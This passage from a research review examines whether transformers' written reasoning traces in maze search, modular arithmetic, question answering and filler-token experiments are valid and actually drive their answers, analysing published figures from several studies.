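The 2025 version contains a more extreme case. A network trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved about 25 of 1,000 Drunkard's Walk caves, and only one of those solutions had a trace that passed the stricter checker.

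Results also differ between training runs, though it is hard to tell by how much. A second Searchformer-style network, with different starting weights, solved 64.9% of mazes of the kind it was trained on. Valmeekam and colleagues report that 58.9% of these correct answers had valid traces, compared with 81.1% for the first network. But on every test set, the second network's validity figure is just below its accuracy (on Wilson mazes, for example, validity is 42.6% and accuracy is 43.3%). This suggests that its validity figures are shares of all mazes, not just those it solved. If so, about 91% of its correct answers on the kind of maze it was trained on had valid traces.

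Most invalid traces had formatting errors. Across all the Wilson-trained network's answers, 42.6% of traces were valid and 35.8% could not be parsed. In another 10.2%, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list. The breakdown does not separate correct answers from wrong ones, so it does not show how many correct paths followed a trace with only a formatting error.

In another 8.2% of cases, the network wrote a legal search that reached the goal but then gave a different path as its answer. These cases are the clearest evidence in the breakdown about the link from trace to answer, because the network cannot simply have copied its answer from the search.

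A transformer can reproduce A\* much more reliably than this. Lehnert and colleagues trained some of their networks on a version of A\* that always breaks ties the same way, so each maze has exactly one right trace. On more than 90% of test mazes, networks trained on traces reproduced both the trace and the path with no wrong tokens, often over thousands of tokens. This test is stricter than the checker because it would reject a legal trace that explored (1, 1) before (0, 0) in the small maze.

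The test mazes were the same kind as the training mazes, though. When Valmeekam and colleagues ran their checker on Searchformer models trained on 30 by 30 mazes, they again found many correct paths after invalid traces, at every model size from 15 million to 175 million parameters. Fewer than 1% of the traces in those models' training data were wrong, probably too few to explain the result.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on A\* traces written as English sentences. On the three kinds of maze without loops, it solved at least 99.3% of problems, and every correct answer had a valid trace. On the caves, it solved 53.4% of problems, and only 33.7% of those correct answers had valid traces.

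But the same model, fine-tuned to answer without a trace, solved 61.5% of the caves. If a model can find the path without writing out a search, it is not surprising that its answer is often correct even when the search it writes is faulty. The small networks trained from scratch could rarely do this. In the 2025 version, they solved 4% of Wilson mazes without a trace and 50% with one.

### Arithmetic on a dependency graph

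Maze experiments show that a model can give a correct answer after an invalid trace, but we can tell little from the published counts about how this happens. The arithmetic experiments are more informative. They use iGSM, which *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether small language models learn to reason or only memorise solution templates.

Each problem describes a small hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals that have organs. Every sentence gives one quantity, either as a number or in terms of other quantities, and the sentences come in random order. Puduppully and colleagues work through an example with these facts:

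- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The reference trace gives each quantity a letter and computes it from earlier ones:

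$$
\begin{aligned}
w &= 18 && \text{(ilea per manatee)}\\
A &= 3 + w = 21 && \text{(manatees per salt marsh)}\\
Q &= A = 21 && \text{(salivary glands per manatee)}\\
m &= Q + w = 39 \to 16 && \text{(organs per manatee)}\\
z &= A \times m = 336 \to 14 && \text{(organs per salt marsh)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The number of organs per manatee does not appear in the problem. The network has to classify ilea and salivary glands as organs, add them up, and leave out the walruses. A quantity is needed exactly when a path in the problem's dependency graph leads from it to the quantity in the question, so deciding which sentences matter is a reachability problem.

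Difficulty depends mainly on the number of operations. Setting a number, copying a number, and adding, subtracting or multiplying two numbers each count as one operation. The manatee problem has five operations.

After parsing a trace, the program makes four checks:

- Every symbol has a definition before its first use.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the dependency graph prescribes.
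- The arithmetic is right, modulo 23.
- The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing $21 \times 16 = 15$ would fail the arithmetic check. Writing $m = A + w$ would fail the dependency check, even though the result would be the same because $A$ and $Q$ are both 21.

A step can still pass the check if it combines the right quantities wrongly. In one problem, the network had to multiply the number of each animal by the number of bones that animal has, then add the products. It multiplied crocodiles by lizard bones and lizards by crocodile bones, and its trace counted as valid even though it answered 22 instead of 20.

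### How right answers survive wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained a twelve-layer network on about 50 million generated problems of up to 15 operations, each with a valid trace containing only the necessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several levels. The last column shows how many of the invalid traces would pass if the checker did not compare them with the problem.

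| Operations | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with an invalid trace (%) | Of these invalid traces, passed every syntactic and arithmetic check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 63.2 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

At 15 operations, the most in training, nearly every correct answer has a valid trace. At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers have an invalid trace. Of those 750 traces, 384 parse, define every symbol they use and contain no arithmetic errors. Checking the arithmetic alone would not catch these 384, because they fail only when the program compares them with the problem. In almost all of them, a step uses the wrong quantity.

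At 23 operations, 377 traces used a wrong quantity but still reached the right answer. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result. In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the error reached the final calculation but did not change the answer, and in the remaining 4, the trace never used the wrong value again.

One of the cancelling errors comes from a problem about national parks. The network computed the number of animals in a park as 15 when it should have been 6. The answer depended only on the difference between this number and another that was 5 greater, so the error cancelled out.

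Coincidences like these are common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. The answer is 0 in 14% to 16% of problems. In these traces, the answer usually follows from the written steps, including the wrong one, so they are weak evidence that the network reached its answer through steps it didn't write down. Such a trace is invalid, but it may still faithfully record a faulty calculation that gave the right answer by chance.

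A few traces do suggest that the network computed something without writing it down. In one, it had to multiply by a quantity that equaled 0 but that it had never defined. It wrote $q$, a symbol that stood for 13, but calculated with 0, so the correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written symbol. At 23 operations, only 14 of the 750 invalid traces belong to this category, which also includes steps in the wrong order and symbols defined twice.

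### How much an invalid trace proves

Trace validity is a strict measure, because one illegal step invalidates the whole trace. If each operation in a maze trace had a 99.9% chance of being legal, independently of the others, a trace of 1,000 operations would be valid only 37% of the time. The error can also be trivial. Of the 750 invalid arithmetic traces, 352 did not parse. In the example Puduppully and colleagues give of this failure, the network defined a lowercase u and then wrote an uppercase U.

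The network made far more errors per step on problems longer than any it had trained on, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Of all traces with 15 operations, including those with wrong answers, 98.8% were valid. If errors are independent, that means about 99.9% of operations were legal. At the same rate, 98% of traces with 23 operations would be valid, but only 42% were, which corresponds to about 96% of operations being legal.

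Even so, validity remained a good guide to whether the answer was right. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. At 20 operations, the figures were 96% and 32%. The correlation coefficient between validity and correctness, calculated from Puduppully and colleagues' counts, is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23, although they describe the correlation as dropping on larger problems. The number of invalid traces grows with difficulty, but about a third of them ended in a correct answer at every level from 20 to 23 operations.

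A network trained to answer without any trace got 17.7% of the hardest problems right, little better than always answering 0. The comparison is rough, since the problems on which a trace goes wrong are probably harder than average, but it suggests that even the rejected traces helped the model answer.

The 31.6% also applies to these networks, not to iGSM in general. Ye, Xu and colleagues reported that their network gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, while the network of Puduppully and colleagues did so on 39.7%. Even if the original network had answered all the other problems correctly with invalid traces, only 23.2% of its correct answers would have had invalid traces. But the newer result was stable across three training runs, one of them twice as long, ranging from 29% to 32%.

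Ye, Xu and colleagues took success on longer problems as a sign that the network had learned to reason. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, so their scores could not show when a right answer followed wrong steps. Puduppully and colleagues check for such cases, but they do not measure faithfulness, and they point out that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

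We cannot assume that traces are as reliable on harder problems as the figures show them to be on familiar ones. This matters because people most need a trustworthy record when they cannot easily check the answer, and such problems are often harder than the ones used to test the model.

This is a good argument against extrapolating from familiar problems. But changing the problems doesn't always make traces less reliable. The Searchformer-style network's correct answers had valid traces more often on the four kinds of maze it had never seen. Anyone who wants to rely on traces for a new kind of problem would have to measure their validity on that kind.

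## Training on wrong traces

Training a network on the wrong traces can test whether the content of a trace matters. The problems and answers stay correct, and only the text between them changes. If correct traces help because they teach a procedure, such as A\* search, replacing each one with the trace of another problem should remove the benefit. The new trace has the right form, but it records a search around different walls towards a different goal, and it doesn't lead to the answer that follows it.

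Valmeekam and colleagues ran this experiment on mazes, where swapped traces worked as well as correct ones and sometimes much better. Puduppully and colleagues ran it on iGSM arithmetic, where swapped traces were worse than no trace.

The researchers paired the swapped traces with problems at random, so a network trained on them can't use the maze to predict the trace or the trace to predict the path. Because the network is trained to predict the next token, training does little to make it connect the trace with either one. It presumably works out whatever it gets right from the prompt.

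### Mazes with another maze's search

Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the A\* traces among their 500,000 training mazes but kept each maze paired with its shortest path. They also trained a network on Wilson mazes with no traces. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
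|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, training on either correct or swapped traces raises accuracy from 10% to about 80%. Swapped traces lead by 3.4 points, which is too small to mean much with only one training run per network. But among networks trained on Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces lead by 33 points, both on those mazes and on the Drunkard's Walk caves. Swapped traces also did better when training began from different starting weights, scoring 86.8% on Searchformer-style mazes compared with 64.9% for correct traces. A network trained on traces shuffled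 in a different random order scored 86.4%.

None of the traces that the swapped-trace networks generated passed the checker. In about 60% of these traces, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list, generally because the search began somewhere other than the start. In about 30%, the first error was exploring a wall.

The table doesn't include a network trained only on answers for Searchformer-style mazes, so we don't know how much either kind of trace helps on them. A network might do fairly well without any trace, because these mazes often have several correct paths.

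The Wilson results refute the general claim that a trace must be about the problem to help, but they do not show that a network trained on correct traces ignores the traces it writes. Its training favors using them, because a correct A\* trace contains the whole path. The 33-point gap is a hint that it does use them. If it found its paths from the maze alone, as the swapped-trace network presumably does, mistakes in its traces should not have led to so many wrong answers.

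Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces, then recovered as they approached a full swap, eventually matching or exceeding the accuracy with correct traces. Networks solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes with a quarter of their traces swapped, 61.8% with half swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped.

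They conclude that traces need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest more cautiously that perhaps what matters is a consistent pattern for the model to fit. A simpler explanation may be that a network trained on a mixture has to learn two ways of answering, reading the path off a correct trace and working from the maze when the trace is useless. It gets fewer examples of each, and it has to tell which kind of trace it has just written. The curve is consistent with both explanations.

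The results for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B are weaker evidence that swapped traces help. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely in line with those of the small networks, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But fine-tuning on answers alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing. On depth-first mazes, the model solved 78.2% with answers alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On the caves, accuracy was highest with answers alone, lower with correct traces and lowest with swapped traces, at 38.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may already have seen maze problems in its original training and needed only to learn the answer format.

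### Rewarding only the answer

Developers of large reasoning models often follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Valmeekam and colleagues used a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The network made 16 attempts at each of 10,000 new mazes, and a program scored the final paths. Training then made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for that maze. The reward did not depend on the trace, but training made the trace's tokens more or less likely along with the rest of the attempt.

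The Searchformer-style network trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze. Over the same period, the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures at each checkpoint shows what happened to every 100 mazes:

| Checkpoint | Correct, valid trace | Correct, invalid trace | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6 | 10.6 | 43.8 |
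| 70 | 53.8 | 28.6 | 17.6 |
| 140 | 38.7 | 50.4 | 10.9 |

In the first half of this training, the network solved more mazes both with valid traces and with invalid ones. In the second half, solutions with valid traces became less common than they had been at the start of training, so all of the overall improvement came from correct paths that followed invalid searches. In most of the new errors, the network closed a cell that was not on the open list. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of traces with this as their first error rose from 18% to 40%, while the share with formatting errors fell from 31% to 22%.

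The network trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces did not change in this way. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct answers still had valid traces. A Wilson maze has only one direct route, so a faulty search is less likely to end in a correct path. Rewarding correct paths may therefore indirectly help keep the search valid. This would explain the difference between the two networks, but nobody has tested it.

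Reinforcement learning also helped the swapped-trace networks. The Wilson network reached 99.5% accuracy and the Searchformer-style network 98.5%, both still without a single valid trace. The partly swapped networks reversed their earlier order, with accuracy now rising from 82.5% with a quarter of traces swapped to 87.9% with half and 91.2% with three quarters. Only 13% of the three-quarters network's correct answers had a valid trace.

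Valmeekam and colleagues take this as further evidence that the meaning of the trace is not the main source of the benefit. The result is good evidence that rewarding answers does not by itself make traces valid, but weaker evidence that the traces have no effect on the answers. Before this stage, nothing in training pushed a swapped-trace network to fit its trace to the maze. Reinforcement learning does, because any trace that happens to help the network find the path becomes more likely. By the end, the trace could carry information about the maze in a form that the A\* checker rejects.

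### Swapped and scrambled arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues gave each arithmetic problem the trace of another problem, either chosen at random or matched for the number of operations. In a second experiment, they kept each problem's own trace but shuffled all the tokens in the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its sentences. The shuffled text still contained the names and values, but no reader could follow it.

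The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A network that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
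| First 75% scrambled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped-trace network's overall score of 82% comes mostly from easy problems, although it resembles the maze result. Nearly half of the test problems have four operations or fewer, and the network solves almost all of them. It solves 82% of problems with seven operations, 37% with ten and 20% with fifteen. On problems longer than those in training, it does barely better than always answering 0. The answers-only network declines similarly but scores somewhat higher, with 94%, 58% and 25% at the same three sizes. Swapping traces only between problems with the same number of operations made no real difference, so the length of the swapped traces was not the problem.

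Two examples show what the swapped-trace network writes. In one problem, a bass has 11 of one kind of bone, a shark has the same number of another kind, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The network wrote three definitions about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, all equal to 0, and then correctly answered 11. Puduppully and colleagues call such a trace pure ritual. In the other problem, an enclosure has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and the question is how many animals it has. The network wrote the same three definitions with two of the letters changed and answered 7, which is also correct because the total, 30, is 7 modulo 23.

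Scrambled traces differ because they still contain information about the problem. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy, even on problems longer than any in training, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. One likely reason accuracy held up is that the early sentences mostly state simple values, which the network can find again in the prompt. Scrambling 30% roughly halved accuracy at 20 operations. With 75% or more scrambled, the networks mostly failed to stop writing on long problems, which explains how they could score below 15%.

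(The percentages refer to sentences. Because the researchers always scrambled whole ones, the 10% and 30% settings scrambled 21% and 29% of the tokens on average. Those averages include many short problems, in which one sentence can be most of the trace.)

A scrambled passage can also affect what comes after it. In one example, a network trained with 30% scrambling wrote a jumble of words, symbols and numbers. It then continued in well-formed sentences, using 13 and 22 as the values of two quantities it had never legibly defined. Both values and the final answer were correct. In another, it took 5 from the jumble where the correct value was 19. The later arithmetic was correct, but the answer was wrong because of this mistake. The network had apparently learned to use text that no reader could interpret, although proving this would require intervening on the jumble.

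### Wrong traces in question answering

In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer ordinary questions about a passage of text. Each training trace had two steps. The first classified the question, for example by whether it asked about something that happened during another event, and the second quoted the fact that answered it. The incorrect traces had a wrong category and wrong facts but were still paired with the right answer.

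The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. CoTemp has questions about overlapping events, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has questions about short artificial stories.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
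| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lost in three. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the structure of the traces and ignore their meaning. But answers alone beat correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, so in most of these tests correct traces gave no benefit that could depend on their being correct. The clear exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where both kinds of trace helped a lot and correct ones helped more.

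The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On CoTemp, the two smaller models trained on them scored 57% and 74% for quoting the right fact. On MARCO, they scored higher on that step than the models trained on correct traces. Training only on wrong facts seems unlikely to produce these scores unless the scoring gives credit for partial matches or the wrong facts overlapped with the right ones.

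In the same study, 100 people also rated the traces, 25 for each type. They found the two-step correct traces the easiest to follow and the long traces of DeepSeek's R1 the hardest. For training, the order was nearly reversed. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models tested, and the two-step traces gave the lowest. This is a reason not to judge a trace's usefulness for training by how easily people can follow it.

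### Dots in place of words

One explanation for the maze results is that a trace gives the network more positions at which to compute, regardless of which tokens fill them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this idea by replacing the trace with a row of dots.

In the main task, called 3SUM, the network gets a list of digit tuples and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10, which counts as 0, and so do their second digits. A useful trace for this task lists the sum of every pair. The sum of 73 and 27 is 90, and adding 10 gives 00. No pair's sum depends on another's, so a network can compute them all at once, one at each dot, and then look for a third tuple that brings one of the sums to zero.

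On lists of 12 tuples, a four-layer transformer scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. On an easier task about pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots and 78.7% without. To check that the network used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a trained network and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

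The network learned this from a training set in which half the examples contained the written pair sums. Without those examples, its accuracy on lists of 14 was about 71%, no better than with no dots. Mixing in traces whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not help.

Dots also can't lengthen the chain of calculations, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. They only add room for parallel calculations. Pfau and colleagues point out that even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the length of the input, the theoretical limits of a single forward pass still apply, including the one on reachability.

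Early commercial models did not benefit from filler tokens, but some recent ones do. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without a chain of thought. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, whose score on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Counting sequences worked about as well as dots, while scrambled sequences did worse.

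Brauer and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity at the filler dots. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, they could read the first number off the early dots, the second off later ones, and the sum just before the answer. In another test, on sums with one recalled number, they replaced the stored activity at the dots with activity from a different question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The activity at the dots therefore affected the answer, even though the visible text there was only dots.

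A swapped trace could work the same way. It gives a maze network thousands of extra positions, and its text contains no results from the maze. But Pfau and colleagues' networks learned to use dots only with the help of suitable written examples, and the swapped-trace networks had none. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a maze network on dots, which would have been the most direct test.

### Why the two tasks disagree

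Extra positions would explain part of the difference between mazes and arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder iGSM problems need more serial computation, with each result depending on the one before, whereas the unfamiliar mazes have different layouts but stay on the same 30 by 30 grid. Positions without useful text cannot lengthen a chain of calculations, so swapped traces should fail on long arithmetic problems if this explanation is right, and they did. It would also explain why they failed at fifteen operations, which is within the training range.

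The form of the answer may also matter. An iGSM answer is a single number, whereas a maze path is a list of cells, so the network runs more forward passes as it writes the path and can read back the cells it has already written. This is consistent with Qwen3-8B solving nearly every Wilson maze without a trace. It can't fully explain the small networks' results, since the answers-only network wrote the same kind of list and solved 10% of the mazes.

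The arithmetic results don't fit the explanation that Valmeekam and colleagues favour, which is that wrong traces help because their format is consistent. Swapped iGSM traces are as regular as swapped maze traces, but they did more harm than good. A consistent format therefore isn't enough to make a trace helpful, though it might be necessary.

The same group's broader and openly speculative proposal is to treat the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares it to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. The proposal allows for traces that mean nothing to a reader, but it doesn't explain why some additions work and others don't. It also fits swapped traces poorly, because a network trained on them has not learned to match its trace to the problem.

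Another possibility is that traces help mostly during training, though neither study tests this. A maze path is short, while an A\* trace can run to thousands of tokens. Even the wrong trace shows which cells are neighbours and how far they are from a goal. That could help a network trained from scratch on only 500,000 mazes. It would help much less with Qwen3-8B, which was already extensively pretrained, or with iGSM, where the network is trained on about 50 million problems. This explanation matches where swapped traces helped and where they didn't, but other differences between the experiments might also explain the pattern.

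None of these explanations accounts for swapped traces beating correct ones by 33 points. The most likely reason is that errors build up. A network trained on correct traces has to keep track of its search over a very long text, and if its answer relies on that text, one error can make the path wrong. Training on swapped traces avoids this problem because the trace doesn't describe the maze being solved. The first-error counts fit this explanation. Across the five kinds of maze, 31% of traces from the Searchformer-style network trained on correct traces had formatting errors, compared with 4% for its swapped-trace counterpart. For the Wilson networks, the figures were 36% and 10%.

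This explanation can cover both tasks if we also consider how well a network does without a useful trace, though this is again an inference. In iGSM, the network writes correct traces almost perfectly up to fifteen operations, and direct answers fail well before that, so training on correct traces works much better. It still works better at 23 operations, where most of the traces the network writes are invalid, because direct answers are hardly better than always guessing the same answer. On Searchformer-style mazes, the search the network writes often goes wrong, and the network can evidently find many paths without it.

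If this explanation is right, swapped traces should lose their advantage in mazes where finding the path directly is much harder. Valmeekam and colleagues could have tested this in their length experiment, but they included only a network trained on correct traces.

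## Traces that contain more steps than the problem needs

A valid trace can contain steps that the problem did not require. A search may follow a route that turns out to be too long, or a calculation may include a quantity that isn't needed for the answer. In experiments on layered graphs, mazes and iGSM arithmetic, the length of a network's traces and the absence of unneeded steps both depended heavily on the traces it had learned from. Readers often use these features to draw conclusions about the learned algorithm, taking a long trace as a sign of hard work and a trace with no unneeded steps as a sign of planning.

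### Two ways to search for a shortest path

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained networks to find the path with the lowest total weight through a layered graph. Each edge leads from one layer to the next and has a whole-number weight. The first layer contains only the start, and the last only the destination.

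Their small example has five nodes, n0 to n4, and its cheapest path is n0, n2, n3, n4, at a cost of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Suppose the only other route goes through n1, which costs 2 to reach, and that the edge from n1 to n3 also costs 2. Each step of a trace gives a partial path and its cost so far:

| Step | Dynamic programming | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n0 n1, cost 2 | n0 n1, cost 2 |
| 2 | n0 n2, cost 1 | n0 n1 n3, cost 4 |
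| 3 | n0 n1 n3, cost 4 | n0 n1 n3 n4, cost 5 |
| 4 | n0 n2 n3, cost 3 | n0 n2, cost 1 |
| 5 | n0 n2 n3 n4, cost 4 | n0 n2 n3, cost 3 |
| 6 | | n0 n2 n3 n4, cost 4 |

Dynamic programming finds the lowest-weight path to every node in one layer before it moves on to the next, so it examines each edge once. The depth-first search follows the route through n1 to the end, then finds a lower-weight path to n3 and has to repeat the last edge. If it had tried n2 first, it would also have needed only five steps. Both traces are valid because every path weight is correct and neither search extends a path to a node after finding a lower-weight one.

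The difference grows with the size of the graph. For a ten-node graph that Alberghi and colleagues write out in full, dynamic programming takes 16 steps and depth-first search takes 24. The depth-first search reaches the destination six times, at costs of 8, 6, 5, 7, 4 and 6. The training graphs had up to seven layers after the start, with up to six nodes in each inner layer. Their depth-first traces averaged 58 steps, about 75% more than the average of 33 for dynamic programming.

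The researchers trained three-layer transformers from scratch on each kind of trace. With 200,000 graphs, only the network trained on the inefficient traces generalised well to new graphs. That network also had more text to learn from because its traces were longer, so the researchers then trained both networks on 128 million tokens. The inefficient traces still gave better results, even though they covered about 200,000 graphs and the efficient ones about 340,000.

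The network does not seem to need the extra steps to solve the problem. With 340,000 graphs, the network trained on efficient traces also generalised well, while one trained on the same number of graphs without traces failed on the larger ones. A six-layer network reached similar accuracy from efficient traces with a quarter of the tokens, although its training also used a different learning-rate schedule. Inefficient traces seem to be easier to learn from, at least for a small network with limited data.

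### Why the longer traces were easier to learn

Alberghi and colleagues attribute the result to how predictable the traces are. They measured next-token confidence, the average probability that a network assigned to the tokens it wrote, and found higher confidence with depth-first traces. A depth-first step usually extends the path from the previous step. Dynamic programming jumps between partial paths, and in this study it took the paths within a layer in random order. In the ten-node graph, dynamic programming has as many as six possible next steps at one point, while depth-first search never has more than two after its first step.

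Several controls test whether length alone could explain the advantage. This table compares each kind of trace with dynamic programming when both networks train on the same number of tokens:

| Training traces | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 33 | (baseline) |
| Paths explored in random order | 43 | Lower |
| Depth-first | 58 | Higher |
| Dynamic programming, each step written twice in a row | 65 | Slightly lower |
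| Dynamic programming, steps randomly ignored and redone later | 65 | Lower |

Three of the four longer kinds of trace did worse than the baseline, so extra length by itself did not help. The comparison with doubled steps is a little unfair because those traces use about twice as many tokens per graph, so the network trained on about half as many graphs. But the depth-first network also trained on fewer graphs, and it did better.

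The evidence for predictability is weaker. A network that has learned its task well will tend to be confident, so high confidence could be a result of successful learning as well as a cause. The main comparison also changes two things at once, since the efficient traces are both shorter and less predictable. Dynamic-programming traces that took the paths within each layer in a fixed order would be both efficient and predictable, but none of the five kinds of trace in the study does this. If such traces worked as well as depth-first ones, the advantage of depth-first traces would come from the order of their steps rather than their inefficiency.

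The extra steps also don't show that the network decided to consider more alternatives. A network trained on depth-first traces writes out routes and abandons them because its training traces contain abandoned routes. The way researchers choose tokens from a trained network can also change how many steps it writes. When they always chose the most likely token, the network trained on randomly redone steps averaged 231 steps, mostly because it got stuck in loops, and found the lowest-weight path only 18% of the time. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, it averaged 74 steps and found the lowest-weight path 81% of the time.

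### Trace length as a measure of effort

People often take a longer trace as a sign that the problem is harder, which is sometimes reasonable. Reachability in large graphs requires long traces, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used more reasoning tokens as the graphs grew.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the assumption on mazes, measuring difficulty by the number of operations in an A\* search. They took a network trained on Wilson mazes with A\* traces and gave it 100 grids with no obstacles, each a square of 22 by 22 cells surrounded by a thick wall. These problems should be very easy. In one example, the goal is four moves from the start, and the A\* trace has 25 operations, or 125 tokens.

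The network solved only 5 of the 100 problems. On some of the easiest, it generated tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000 without giving a path. Adding every cell in the square to the open list once and closing each cell once would take fewer than 5,000 tokens. The network probably failed because it was trained on Wilson mazes, which consist of narrow corridors, and had never seen an open area.

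These traces show that a long trace does not always mean a hard problem. They are not evidence about whether the network adjusts trace length to difficulty on problems it can solve, because the length of a trace that never finishes depends only on the length limit.

Valmeekam and colleagues, a team that includes all four people who wrote *Performative Thinking?*, measured how closely the length of the network's traces followed the length of the true A\* traces. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of traces put the mazes in the same order from shortest trace to longest, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the Wilson-trained network, it was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style ones.

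Imitation is enough to explain the first figure. The network learned to reproduce A\* traces for Wilson mazes, and any good copy of a long trace is also long. The figure alone could also mean that the network has a general ability to judge how difficult a maze is and do as much work as it needs, but some of that ability should then have carried over to other mazes.

The second figure, 0.02, can also mislead, because the network solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes and the figure therefore describes the lengths of failed attempts. A better test would use unfamiliar mazes that the network often solves, such as those generated with Kruskal's algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report a separate figure for those mazes, only 0.41 for all five kinds pooled together.

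(The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation on Wilson mazes was only 0.40. It is more sensitive to extreme values than a rank correlation, so a few traces that ran on far too long could account for the difference.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and that the match between trace length and difficulty on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall. "Recall" seems too weak a word for what the network does on these mazes. The test mazes were new, and nearly all of its correct answers came with a valid trace, which requires legal search steps around unfamiliar arrangements of walls. Trace length follows difficulty on these mazes because the network writes out a search whose length depends on the maze. When the network can no longer produce a proper search, its traces can be any length.

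Even a valid trace doesn't show how many of its steps the network needed to find the answer. The network trained on swapped traces did about as well on Wilson mazes, although its training never linked the length of a trace to the maze in the prompt.

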